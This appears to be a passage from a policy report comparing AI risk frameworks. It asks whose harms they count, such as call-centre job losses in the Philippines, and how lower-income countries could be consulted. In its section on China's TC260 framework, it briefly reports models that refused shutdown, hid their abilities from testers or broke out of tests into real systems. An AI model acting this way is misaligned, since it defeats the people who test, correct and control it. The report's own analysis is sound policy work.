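The loss could eventually reach OpenAI's financial bar too, since the annual losses would add up to more than $200 billion in the twelfth year. But the new loss in any one year would be at most about 0.8% of GDP, so the harm would not be immediate, and it would meet OpenAI's suddenness test only if there were no feasible remedy. A government with a decade to act could retrain workers, attract other industries or pay benefits. Bengio and colleagues report mixed evidence on whether retraining works, and OpenAI does not specify whether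 the affected country must be able to afford the remedy. Even so, it would be hard to show before releasing a model that every remedy would fail.

Job losses more plausibly meet some of OpenAI's other criteria. A causal route to severe economic harm is plausible. The harm could also count as net new, because nobody in 2021 could have automated millions of open-ended customer conversations at a low cost. Measurement is harder, because a developer can test whether a model handles a customer's complaint, but such tests may not predict how many people companies will employ. *Astra* (2026), an Indian classification of AI risks unrelated to OpenAI's model, leaves out economy-wide job losses for a similar reason. Macroeconomic models project them, but nobody can yet verify them in the systems now in use.

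### What developers do instead

AI companies monitor the economic effects of their products separately from their safety frameworks. Anthropic publishes an Economic Index based on how people use Claude. In the September 2025 edition, Singapore's share of use was 4.6 times its share of the working-age population, while India's was 0.27 times and Nigeria's 0.2 times. Microsoft estimates AI adoption by country, largely from anonymised data on Windows users, and adjusts for differences in computer ownership and mobile use.

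This monitoring covers many lower-income countries, but it records where people use AI, and the resulting job losses may be in other countries. If an American bank replaced a Manila call centre with Claude, the activity would appear as American use, and Philippine use might even fall. To detect these job losses, a developer would need to know what work its business customers had automated and who used to do it.

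Developers also test models on real work. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced GDPval, a set of tasks from 44 occupations, including customer service, in the nine industries that contribute most to American output. The results can give outsourcing countries some idea of which jobs are vulnerable, but OpenAI did not design the test around their workers or languages.

The companies' policy ideas have a similar limitation. In October 2025 Anthropic published proposals from economists and other researchers, including training grants, taxes on AI use and public investment funds. Most would rely on a national government to raise and spend the money. If the United States taxed AI companies to help displaced workers, it would have no obligation to share the proceeds with the Philippines, even if the companies' models had replaced many Filipino jobs.

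### Notice instead of a halt

Halting a release would be a poor way to protect these jobs. Clients could turn to another developer's model, and the countries concerned would lose tools that could help their own doctors, farmers and teachers. Bengio and colleagues note that the same uses of AI often both raise productivity and put workers at risk.

Reaching a threshold could instead require the developer to warn governments. Contact centres in the Philippines earn about $20,000 a year per worker, or roughly $10 an hour for a 2,000-hour year. A developer could set its threshold at the point where a model handles most of a typical agent's calls to the same standard for less than $10 an hour. Once a model reached that threshold, the developer would tell labour ministries which tasks and languages the model could handle, what it cost to run and when customers would get it.

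This would be close to existing practice. OpenAI already promises policy work as well as safeguards at some thresholds. A High cyber rating commits it to help improve cyberdefence policies, and a Critical biological or chemical rating commits it to contribute to public policy and pandemic preparedness. OpenAI also defines its High threshold for AI self-improvement partly in terms of a job, as equivalent to giving each of its researchers a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. The company can also give notice quickly. In August 2026, it publicly warned that its Astra model might have Critical cyber abilities, one day after reaching that conclusion.

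*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) makes a good case against using capability thresholds for labour displacement. It argues that security policy should respond to what models can do, because being caught unprepared is so damaging. Labour policy can wait for visible changes in jobs and wages, because the disruption will probably take years. An early warning could also harm students by putting them off careers that might last another decade. The industry might learn little from one, since outsourcing companies test new models themselves, and IBPAP cut its targets without any such notice.

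Waiting for observable effects works less well where the statistics are poor or the losses are hard to see. Call centres have high staff turnover, so many could shrink by 10% a year without dismissing anyone. Workers with only two months of benefits cannot stay unemployed for long and may take badly paid informal jobs. The unemployment rate could therefore stay low while incomes fell.

Giving notice would burden a developer far less than a halt would, so a false alarm would do less damage. But a few months' warning before a release would not help much with a decline that lasted nine years. Regular figures after the release would be more useful, especially on how much customer service work companies were automating in each language. A developer could collect some of these figures from its business customers, and crossing the threshold could commit it to doing so. The Philippine government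 could then decide sooner whether to extend unemployment benefits beyond two months, although it would still have to find the money.

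## Whether a different drafter produces a different list

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not cover fraud, election manipulation or job losses. If it leaves them out because an AI company wrote it, lists by governments and standards bodies should look different. Official lists in Europe, the United States, China and India overlap with the companies' lists more than critics might expect, and differ most clearly on manipulation and employment.

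### The European Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice gives them a voluntary way to show that they comply. The European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting and published the final text in July 2025.

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* contains the part on severe risks and a statement from the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for it. They had worked in industry, academia and policymaking, and they revised the chapter over nine months in response to AI companies, civil society groups and other experts. The Commission counted more than 1,000 participants in the Code as a whole. No company has described a process as open for its own framework. But the drafters already knew the field. Yoshua Bengio, who led the International AI Safety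 Report, also chaired one of the Code's working groups.

The list of main risks became shorter between drafts. The first draft, in November 2024, included large-scale discrimination. METR's *Safety and Security Framework*, a sample policy based mainly on the third draft of March 2025, has four main risks: cyberattack; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The final version made those four compulsory and left discrimination among many other risks for companies to consider. The chairs wrote of "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints but did not explain this change. The number of commitments for the most advanced models also fell, from 16 in the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) to ten in the final chapter, though the drafters may have merged some.

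For each of the four compulsory risks, a company must define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that its model has not reached. It may release the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. Otherwise it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and if necessary restrict it, withdraw it or hold it back. The company decides what counts as acceptable but must justify that decision to the EU's AI Office. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand that a company restrict or withdraw a model.

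The Code is much looser about other risks. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, companies must always assess the four risks and are also expected to identify others. The Code's examples include major accidents, threats to privacy, the concentration of power and animal welfare. It does not name fraud or unemployment, although a company could put a very large case of either under "economic security". For these other risks, a company can use something other than capability tiers if tiers are unsuitable.

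Slow harms are more likely to qualify under the Code than under OpenAI's criteria. The Code treats speed and irreversibility as features that contribute to a systemic risk, and it has no equivalent of OpenAI's suddenness test. The loss of call centre jobs over nine years would therefore not be excluded just for being gradual.

It might also fail because a systemic risk under the Code must have a significant impact on the EU's market. If American banks replaced their Filipino call centres with AI, the effect on that market might be very small. The Code tells companies to consider how vulnerable the affected society is, which is close to what Ireri and colleagues want for Africa, but a company could follow that instruction without looking beyond Europe.

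### The American state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover fewer risks than the European Code. SB 53 leaves out manipulation and cyberattacks in which humans direct every step, while the European Code also covers AI help for human attackers. New York's 2026 amendments brought its law close to California's.

Neither state sets a capability level at which a developer must hold back a model. But a developer can face penalties for breaking its own published framework, so a threshold it chose itself may well stop a release.

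The elected legislators who wrote these laws had company frameworks to work from, so their lists are less independent of the companies' than authorship alone would suggest. Williams and Freund describe those frameworks as a foundation for both state laws and for the European rules. Companies and legislators therefore agree on weapons partly because the legislators copied from the frameworks.

### China and India

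TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, released version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework on September 14, 2026. The committee worked under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, the country's internet regulator. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), a notice on the website of the state news agency Xinhua, names the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies and the regulator's data and technology centre as contributors. Other research institutes and companies also took part.

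TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) divides risks into faults in the technology, dangers in its use and wider effects on society. Its entries include biased algorithms, poisoned training data and companion robots that manipulate people's emotions. On cyberattack and loss of control, the Chinese drafters have much the same worries as their counterparts in San Francisco. They describe models that refused to shut down, hid their abilities from testers or broke out of a test into real computer systems. They also warn that AI may be starting to speed up its own improvement.

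TC260 lists the danger that certain countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools. This entry has no counterpart in the American laws or the European Code. The United States restricts chip exports to China as a matter of security policy, so it treats as a safeguard the same action that TC260 lists as a danger.

TC260's grading method also differs from a capability threshold because it considers where people use a system and how widely, as well as how intelligent it is. An ordinary model in a hospital could in theory rank above a stronger one in a toy. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, from a European project that follows Chinese standards, traces these grading principles to the 2025 version. Orembo makes a similar argument about deployment risks.

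The Chinese framework also added employment in 2025. In China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), the law professor Wen Yuheng explains that version 2.0 added challenges to employment and ethics, and that version 3.0 is not mandatory but gives regulators a benchmark. A company that ignored the employment entry would not break any rule. China can still block a release, because since 2023 many providers of generative AI to the public have had to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities, who look closely at political content.

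Chinese drafters also start from a different view of the technology. TC260 calls promoting innovation its first priority, and CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. But concern about extreme risks has grown. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) already found increasing worry in version 2.0 about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

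Chinese officials present the framework as useful to poorer countries too. 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on a state broadcaster's website, quotes Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies on the importance of helping countries in the Global South build their AI capacity. But both contributors 新华网 names are Chinese, and helping countries build AI is not the same as giving them a say in which risks matter.

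India is a better guide to what a country without a leading frontier developer might choose. Its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published the India AI Governance Guidelines in November 2025. They group risks into malicious use, bias and discrimination, failures of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. The last group includes disinformation campaigns and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Like TC260, the Indian drafters were concerned about supply, so they listed disruption from market concentration and geopolitical instability among the systemic risks. They recommended a risk assessment method based on evidence of harm in India. The guidelines are voluntary, and their drafters saw no immediate need for a separate AI law.

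### The lists side by side

| List | Biological weapons | Cyberattack | Loss of control | Manipulation | Fraud | Employment | Effect on a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | Yes | Yes | Partly, through AI self-improvement | No | No | No | Can stop it |
| EU Code of Practice | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory | Not named | Not named | Can stop it, at a level the company sets |
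| California and New York laws | Yes | Only if the model acts largely on its own | Yes | No | Only if the model acts largely on its own | No | The company must follow its own published framework |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but without tiers | Only theft by a model acting on its own | No | Can stop it if OpenAI finds the risk unacceptable |
| China, TC260 framework | Yes (version 2.0) | Yes | Yes | Emotional manipulation; political interference (version 1.0) | As part of crime in general (version 1.0) | Yes (version 2.0) | Calls for attention |
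| India, AI Governance Guidelines | No separate category | Yes | Yes | Yes, as disinformation | As part of malicious use | No separate category | Calls for attention |

The Chinese entries with a version number come from the 2024 and 2025 editions, which version 3.0 updates.

### Whether the law changed companies' lists

OpenAI dropped persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, a month after the third draft of the European Code. It brought the subject back on May 28, 2026, in the Frontier Governance Framework, its document for Californian and European regulators (OpenAI, 2026).

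The wording of OpenAI's categories leaves little doubt that they came from the European Code and California's law. OpenAI describes harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behavior", the Code's phrase in American spelling, and adds election interference as an example. For loss of control, it combines European wording about people's inability to direct, modify or shut down a model with California's list of crimes (murder, assault, extortion and theft). California's law leaves out manipulation, so OpenAI probably included it because of the European Code.

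The return of manipulation has had limited practical effect so far. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable in any of the four categories. But manipulation is the only category without capability tiers, so nobody outside the company can tell what would count as too persuasive.

The Code requires measurable tiers for manipulation, and OpenAI's public document seems to fall short of that. But for European purposes, the document is a public summary of a fuller framework, which the AI Office has the right to see without redactions. The fuller framework could include such tiers, as well as risks beyond the four, which companies should look for under the Code and which the summary does not mention.

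The law also changed which governments OpenAI acknowledges. The newer document names the European Commission and "other government agencies" alongside the US government, and gives the board of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of the risks for EU purposes. OpenAI added the Commission after the EU passed a law covering a large market where OpenAI wants to sell. The other agencies could in principle include Kenya's government, but OpenAI has much less reason to ask for its advice.

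None of this changed OpenAI's original list. The Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks and still has three categories. Anthropic has made a similar division by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal duties, as Williams and Freund note. In February 2026, less than two months after California's law took effect, Anthropic removed the references to cyber operations from its main policy, although the law covers some cyberattacks.

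Google DeepMind may be an exception. It added manipulation to its main framework in September 2025, two months after the Commission published the final Code, which Google signed. The timing suggests that the Code played a part, but Google DeepMind was also doing its own research on manipulation and could have added the category anyway.

### How much depends on the drafter

A fair test would change only the drafter and keep the task and legal power the same. These lists differ in all three. Two of the comparisons are still useful because each holds one factor roughly constant.

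OpenAI wrote both of its frameworks, but the one for regulators has an extra category for manipulation, a broader one for loss of control and a far lower severity bar. A different legal purpose was therefore enough to change the list without a change of author. European drafters influenced the result, but only because companies had a legal reason to follow their Code.

The European Code and the Preparedness Framework have different authors but a similar purpose, since both can stop a release. The Code makes manipulation a compulsory category and widens loss of control, while keeping weapons and cyberattack. It does not make fraud or employment compulsory, even though more than 1,000 participants had the chance to comment. This is some evidence that corporate self-interest is not the only reason those two are left out, but it is weakened by the fact that the European drafters built on the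 companies' work and many participants came from the same field. A drafting group of bank regulators and trade unions might have chosen differently.

China's framework is better evidence that concern about cyberattack and loss of control extends beyond American companies, because TC260, which drafted it, answers to a government with little reason to adopt those companies' priorities. But its drafters relied on industry reports for their examples of models that resisted shutdown or escaped from tests, so they were responding to some of the same incidents as those companies.

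Legal force seems to explain the length of a list at least as well as authorship does. Only the Chinese framework lists employment, and it cannot stop a release. The European drafters kept discrimination in the Code but moved it out of the compulsory part. A drafter can easily add an entry to a list that only identifies risks for attention. If the same entry could stop the release of a model worth billions of dollars, companies would demand a test, a threshold and a reason, and the drafter would have to supply them.

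The drafter's own position most affects what each list counts as a loss. TC260 included a shortage of chips because China faces one. The EU asked about effects on its own market, and India's drafters wanted evidence of harm in India. A government in Nairobi or Dhaka would probably also focus on harms at home, and might well put mobile money fraud or the loss of garment jobs near the top. But the lists from China and India are advisory, so they cannot show which harms such a government would keep on a binding list, where each one could delay a model that its own hospitals and schools wanted to use.

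## How lower-income countries could be consulted and what it would change

Lower-income countries now have several forums for discussing AI safety with richer governments and developers. Three leaders raised concerns about AI at the UN General Assembly in 2017, and 135 did in 2026, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). But none of these forums can change a company's capability thresholds. When companies have consulted the public, they have mostly asked how chatbots should behave, not which risks should stop a release.

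### Geneva and Bridgetown

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, co-chaired by ambassadors from El Salvador and Estonia. Delegations came from 163 countries, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026) reports that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, later said 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in any discussion on AI. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions, with every UN regional group represented, according to the UN (2026).

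The safety session was about making national rules compatible, so there was little room to discuss what harms the rules should cover. Orembo reports in Tech Policy Press that some delegates raised the question anyway. A delegate from Pakistan said that a small group of countries and companies was writing the safety standards. South Africa's delegate demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, observed that when a few places own most of the AI infrastructure, they also produce most of the evidence about its risks.

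These objections were about who writes the rules. As Orembo reports them, none of the three named a risk that companies should add or a level they should change, so a sympathetic developer would not have known what to do.

Bogantes Zamora was more specific in September. She had led the safety theme in Geneva with Rebecca Finlay, who heads Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together companies and civil society groups. In *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI*, she and Finlay (2026) argued that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against "agreed thresholds", but they did not say who would have to agree on them. They also want a formal channel between the UN's scientific panel and the Dialogue, and a trust fund to help poorer participants attend. They would build a common baseline partly from the Seoul commitments, which give no role to governments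 without a frontier developer.

The second meeting took place in Bridgetown, Barbados, on November 23. 谭 (2026) reported in *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* that more than 250 delegates from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended. Guterres called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with common approaches to testing and independent evaluation of advanced models. He wants governments to develop it within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026), but he leaves office at the end of December.

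Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, made the demands that would affect developers most directly. She agreed that her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said it should be a condition of sale. She also agreed that an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a Barbadian bank. Both ideas would change how a framework responds to harm, but not which risks it lists.

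The summit's formal call to action asked governments, companies and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also proposed regional pools of the chips that run AI models. The World Bank now classifies Barbados and Costa Rica as high-income countries, so neither can represent Kenya or Bangladesh, although both have experience importing the technology.

### The network of government institutes

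Government AI institutes have more direct access to the models, because some test them before release under voluntary arrangements with developers. The institutes' international network began in 2024. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the network's members as Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. Kenya is the only lower-income member and the only African one, as Kenya News Agency's *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch* noted when Kenya joined. India is not a member, although the network planned to meet at India's AI summit in February 2026.

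In December 2025 the members removed "safety" from the network's name and refocused it on measurement, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The network's first best-practice guide, completed in 2026, covers how to choose tests, compare results and draw out a model's full abilities. A company could follow all of this advice and still choose any threshold.

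Membership gives Kenya some influence over how evaluators test models in Swahili, but Kenya is only one of ten members and the only lower-income country among them. The American institute has said it will use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" (NIST, 2026), and the other members presumably have their own interests too.

Kenya can also deal directly with one developer. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Kenya and Anthropic signed a joint declaration in September 2026, days after the company named Kenya in its threat report. The declaration sets up cooperation on responsible AI, research and applications. It could be Kenya's shortest route to influencing a threshold, because Anthropic writes one of the frameworks, but Kenya would have to raise the subject of thresholds itself. The new Africa Public Interest AI Council will advise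 governments, not developers (Njaaga, *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?*).

### Four ways to consult

A company that wanted advice would need different methods for different parts of its framework. Local experts can estimate how a fraud would unfold in Kenya, but their expertise does not entitle them to decide how much risk Kenyans should accept.

#### Expert elicitation

Structured expert elicitation turns expert judgement into probabilities when there is too little historical data. Ireri and colleagues propose a version with two groups. AI specialists, who may live abroad, estimate what models will be able to do. Local specialists, such as public health officials and conflict analysts, estimate what would happen if someone used those abilities in their country.

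The organisers first ask the experts test questions with known answers, and give more weight to those who answer accurately. They then ask the real question and combine the estimates:

combined estimate = sum of (each expert's weight × that expert's estimate)

Suppose three Kenyan payment specialists are asked about a gang whose AI system can attack every mobile wallet in the country over one weekend. They put the chance of the gang emptying a million wallets before anyone stops it at 2%, 10% and 30%. Weighting their estimates by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 gives a combined estimate of 8%, compared with a simple average of 14%.

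If the AI specialists estimate a 25% chance that someone will have such a system within a year and try it, the overall risk is 25% × 8%, or 2%. A developer that assumed a much faster response from banks and phone companies might have used 1% instead of 8%, making the overall risk 0.25%, an eighth as high. These numbers are invented, but the exercise could change the list of risks, because it would help show whether such a fraud could pass OpenAI's suddenness test.

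The result of a consultation depends heavily on who counts as an expert. Where there are few trained specialists, Ireri and colleagues suggest consulting respected local research centres and holding workshops where residents work through possible scenarios. Organisers can run these workshops offline. People who have never used a chatbot may still know how a false rumour spreads from a text message to a local radio station.

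#### Surveys of risk tolerance

A survey can help set how much risk a company accepts, which the frameworks describe without giving a probability. Researchers would draw a random sample of people in each country, explain to them a choice between a benefit and a danger, and vary the odds.

For example, a survey question might describe a medical model that would save 1,000 lives in the country over the next year but might help someone start an outbreak that kills 100,000. The expected deaths equal the lives saved when the chance of an outbreak is 1 in 100. Someone who would accept a chance of 1 in 10,000 but not 1 in 1,000 therefore wants a stricter limit than 1 in 100. The company could compare the median answer in each country with its own risk tolerance.

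The same method could test the severity bar by asking people how large a financial loss would justify delaying a useful product. But people find small probabilities hard to judge, and their answers can change with the wording. Researchers would need to try several versions of the question and treat the result as a range.

Reaching people without internet access is expensive but possible. The World Risk Poll, which Gallup conducts for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, interviewed about 125,000 people in 121 countries in 2021, many of them face to face.

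#### Citizens' panels

A citizens' panel gives a smaller group time to think. Organisers choose people by lot, adjusting the selection so the group resembles the population in age, sex, income and region. Members hear and question experts with differing views, then discuss the issue in small groups and vote on recommendations.

Panels suit questions of value that a short survey handles badly. A panel in Bangladesh could spend a weekend discussing whether a stolen election should count as severe harm even if nobody died. If the members decided it should, they would be asking OpenAI to change its severity bar, and election manipulation would have a better chance of returning to the company's list of risks. A panel could also compare responses, such as halting a release or notifying a labour ministry.

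A few dozen people cannot represent a country's full range of opinion, and whoever chooses the speakers can influence the outcome. A company should therefore let an independent organisation run the panel, and publish the evidence its members heard.

#### A regional testing institute

The regional institute that Orembo proposes under the African Union would consult people indirectly, by producing evidence from the places where they live. Its staff would get access to a model, write prompts in local languages and have fluent speakers check the answers. The staff would then test the whole product in realistic conditions, such as a clinic with an unreliable connection.

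The institute could borrow methods from the existing network. France's institute recommends starting with the decision that the results will inform and running cheap tests before expensive ones, and Singapore's has published advice on testing whole systems. An African institute might begin with a health ministry that wants to know whether a translation tool is safe to use in Amharic before buying it. The institute could first test the tool on a few hundred sentences to see whether it needs a longer trial.

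This method would mainly change which languages are tested and how developers respond to failures. If a model failed to refuse harmful requests in Hausa, the developer could retrain it or restrict it in that language before a wider release. Test results would not determine how many failures are acceptable, and they would affect a release decision only if the developer had agreed in advance to take bad results into account.

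### What happened when developers consulted the public

The closest precedent is OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025). OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries to help it revise its Model Spec, the rulebook for its models. About a third lived in the United States, and others in countries including India, Kenya, Mexico and South Africa. Participants had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language.

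Each person ranked four possible answers to each of between five and 20 prompts on sensitive subjects. OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. The model's rankings matched people's about 80% of the time. They differed most on political material, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers and AI systems turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. The company adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. The update covered political content, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025). OpenAI did not check the final proposals with the participants.

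The sample was far too small to represent individual countries. If a third of the participants lived in the United States, the other 18 countries had about 37 each on average. Even a random sample of 37 Kenyans, evenly split on a question, would have a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

In 2023, Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot. The company trained an experimental model on the results and later used one principle from the project, on respecting disability rights, for Claude 3. Also in 2023, Meta and researchers at Stanford University held a more international forum, where 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed how chatbots should behave.

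These exercises show that companies can consult people in several countries and sometimes change a product as a result, but they are weak evidence that a company would change a capability threshold. OpenAI said it was less likely to adopt changes to the highest-ranking rules in its Model Spec, and a threshold that can delay a release is probably at least as hard to change. OpenAI's reviewers also weighed dangers that participants judging single answers had little reason to consider, including mass manipulation.

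There is better evidence that consultation can change a list of risks when no product is at stake. Raman and colleagues widened their list after their workshops, although they also cited the second draft of the European Code as a reason. They were writing recommendations, so a longer list would not delay any releases of their own.

### Which risks people fear

Survey respondents in lower-income countries have not been asked directly whether they worry more about fraud, jobs and elections than about extreme risks. Mainly for this reason, the available surveys do not show that they do, although critics of the frameworks sometimes assume it.

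The largest source is Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI*. Over one week in December 2025, the company invited everyone with a Claude account to an interview conducted by its own AI. It received 80,508 responses from 159 countries in 70 languages. Claude then sorted the answers into categories, and one person could have several worries. DIGIT lists the five most common:

| Worry | Share of respondents |
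|---|---|
| Unreliable answers | 26.7% |
| Jobs and the economy | 22.3% |
| Loss of human autonomy | 21.9% |
| Weaker thinking skills | 16.3% |
| Governance of AI | 14.7% |

Jobs came second, which partly supports the critics. Fraud and election manipulation did not make the top five, and neither did weapons. Loss of autonomy includes people becoming passive or having to use AI against their wishes, so it is broader than the companies' fear of losing control of AI.

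These are worldwide figures, so they do not show what Kenyans or Bangladeshis fear most. The regional differences in FAUN.dev's *Anthropic Asked 81,000 People What They Want From AI* concern hope as much as fear. People in lower-income countries tended to see AI as an equaliser, while those in Western Europe and North America focused more on governance. Anthropic adds that respondents in low- and middle-income countries often hoped AI would make good education depend less on wealth. A fair consultation might therefore find that some of these countries want faster access to AI, even at higher risk.

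The sample was also limited to people who used Claude and had time to discuss it, and they were probably richer and better connected than their neighbours. It would have missed a farmer who lost her savings to a voice-cloning scam but had no Claude account.

Surveys of random samples give a broader but less detailed picture. In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey of 25 countries, about half of adults in the United States, Italy and Brazil were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16% in South Korea. General worry therefore does not simply rise or fall with a country's income. Across the countries surveyed, a median of 53% trusted the EU to regulate AI well, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China.

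Trust in companies may be lower still. In a separate survey by Anthropic, only 15% of Americans trusted AI companies to decide how to develop and use the technology. A company could ask Kenyans the same question to learn whether their trust is also low.

Researchers would have to ask people both which AI risks worry them and which should stop a company from releasing a model, because even a perfect ranking of worries would not produce a list of thresholds. People tend to mention problems they have experienced, such as a wrong answer or a lost job, and almost nobody has experienced an AI-designed pathogen. Someone can also worry every day about unemployment but want a release stopped only for the risk of a pandemic.

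### Objections and replies

#### Secrecy

Companies cannot publish detailed accounts of how someone might build a weapon, and few lower-income governments have arrangements for sharing such material with developers. This is a strong reason to limit expert elicitation on weapons to vetted people. Companies can still ask people in lower-income countries how many deaths should count as severe or which languages to test, since neither question requires sharing how to build a weapon.

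Evaluators already separate information they can publish from information they should withhold. Canada's institute recommends "selective disclosure", in which evaluators publish the purpose and methods of a test but withhold dangerous data and ways around a model's safeguards. Companies could do the same when they consult lower-income countries, and they would have even less to withhold when the subject is job losses.

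#### Delay

International meetings are much slower than AI development. The next Global Dialogue is due in May 2027, while Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. A company that waited for 163 delegations to agree could not update its framework that often.

But companies do not need to consult on everything. Test scores and safeguards have to change with each model, while a severity bar can last for years. OpenAI has kept its bar since April 2025, long enough to have held several surveys and panels. A company could consult on the bar and the languages every two years and let staff make urgent changes in between, provided it explained them afterwards.

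#### Unrepresentative delegates

A diplomat may know little about mobile wallet fraud, and a campaigner from Nairobi does not represent people in rural Kenya. Whoever sets the agenda can also exclude a question before any delegate arrives. Civil society groups that met after the Geneva Dialogue wanted more transparency in how its agenda is set, according to Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*.

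No single method solves this, but the methods have different weaknesses. Random surveys include people whom no organisation represents, while experts know things that most survey respondents do not. If payment specialists, a citizens' panel and a national survey all put fraud near the top, a developer could not easily dismiss the result as the opinion of a few activists. Where they disagreed, the developer should publish the disagreement rather than average the results.

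#### Governments that manipulate elections

This objection is most serious for election manipulation. A ruling party that uses fake videos has good reason to argue for a loose threshold, and it could use a consultation to learn which tricks a developer can detect. A government might also misuse a request for stricter rules by describing criticism of its president as disinformation and asking the developer to block it.

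Companies already face a milder version of the problem at home. OpenAI, for example, takes advice from the US government, which has military and commercial interests in AI. The best protection is to avoid relying on governments alone. For election risks, a developer could also consult judges, election observers, journalists and opposition parties, and could publish every government's submission. Some of these people would take a risk by speaking openly, so the developer would have to let them contribute anonymously. The danger is smaller for fraud, because a central bank and a developer usually want the same thing.

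#### Consultation without power

A company can consult lower-income countries and still change nothing. OpenAI's internal reviewers had the final say over changes from its 2025 survey, and a government that disliked the result could not appeal. Such consultation could also do harm if the company used it to claim public support for a list it had already chosen.

OpenAI brought manipulation back in its document for regulators when it had a legal reason to do so, but Kenya's market is much smaller than Europe's, so a country like Kenya would need another source of power. Mottley proposes using purchase contracts, because even a small country can refuse to buy. Emmanuel Macron, the French president, told the Bridgetown summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call, a voluntary declaration on AI security, before they can enter a market. Several African health ministries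 buying together could insist on test results in their own languages, because a developer would lose more by refusing all of them than by refusing one.

Such conditions work only on companies that want to sell there. They would not stop a criminal abroad from using the same model against Kenyan banks, and a kill switch cannot disable an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. To prevent those harms, lower-income countries still depend on decisions that developers make for the whole world.

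A developer could voluntarily give up some of its discretion by stating, before a consultation, which parts of its framework are open to change and promising a written answer to each recommendation by a fixed date. OpenAI, which is rewriting its framework now, could start with the languages it tests its models in, because adding Swahili or Bengali does not require agreement on how much risk is acceptable.
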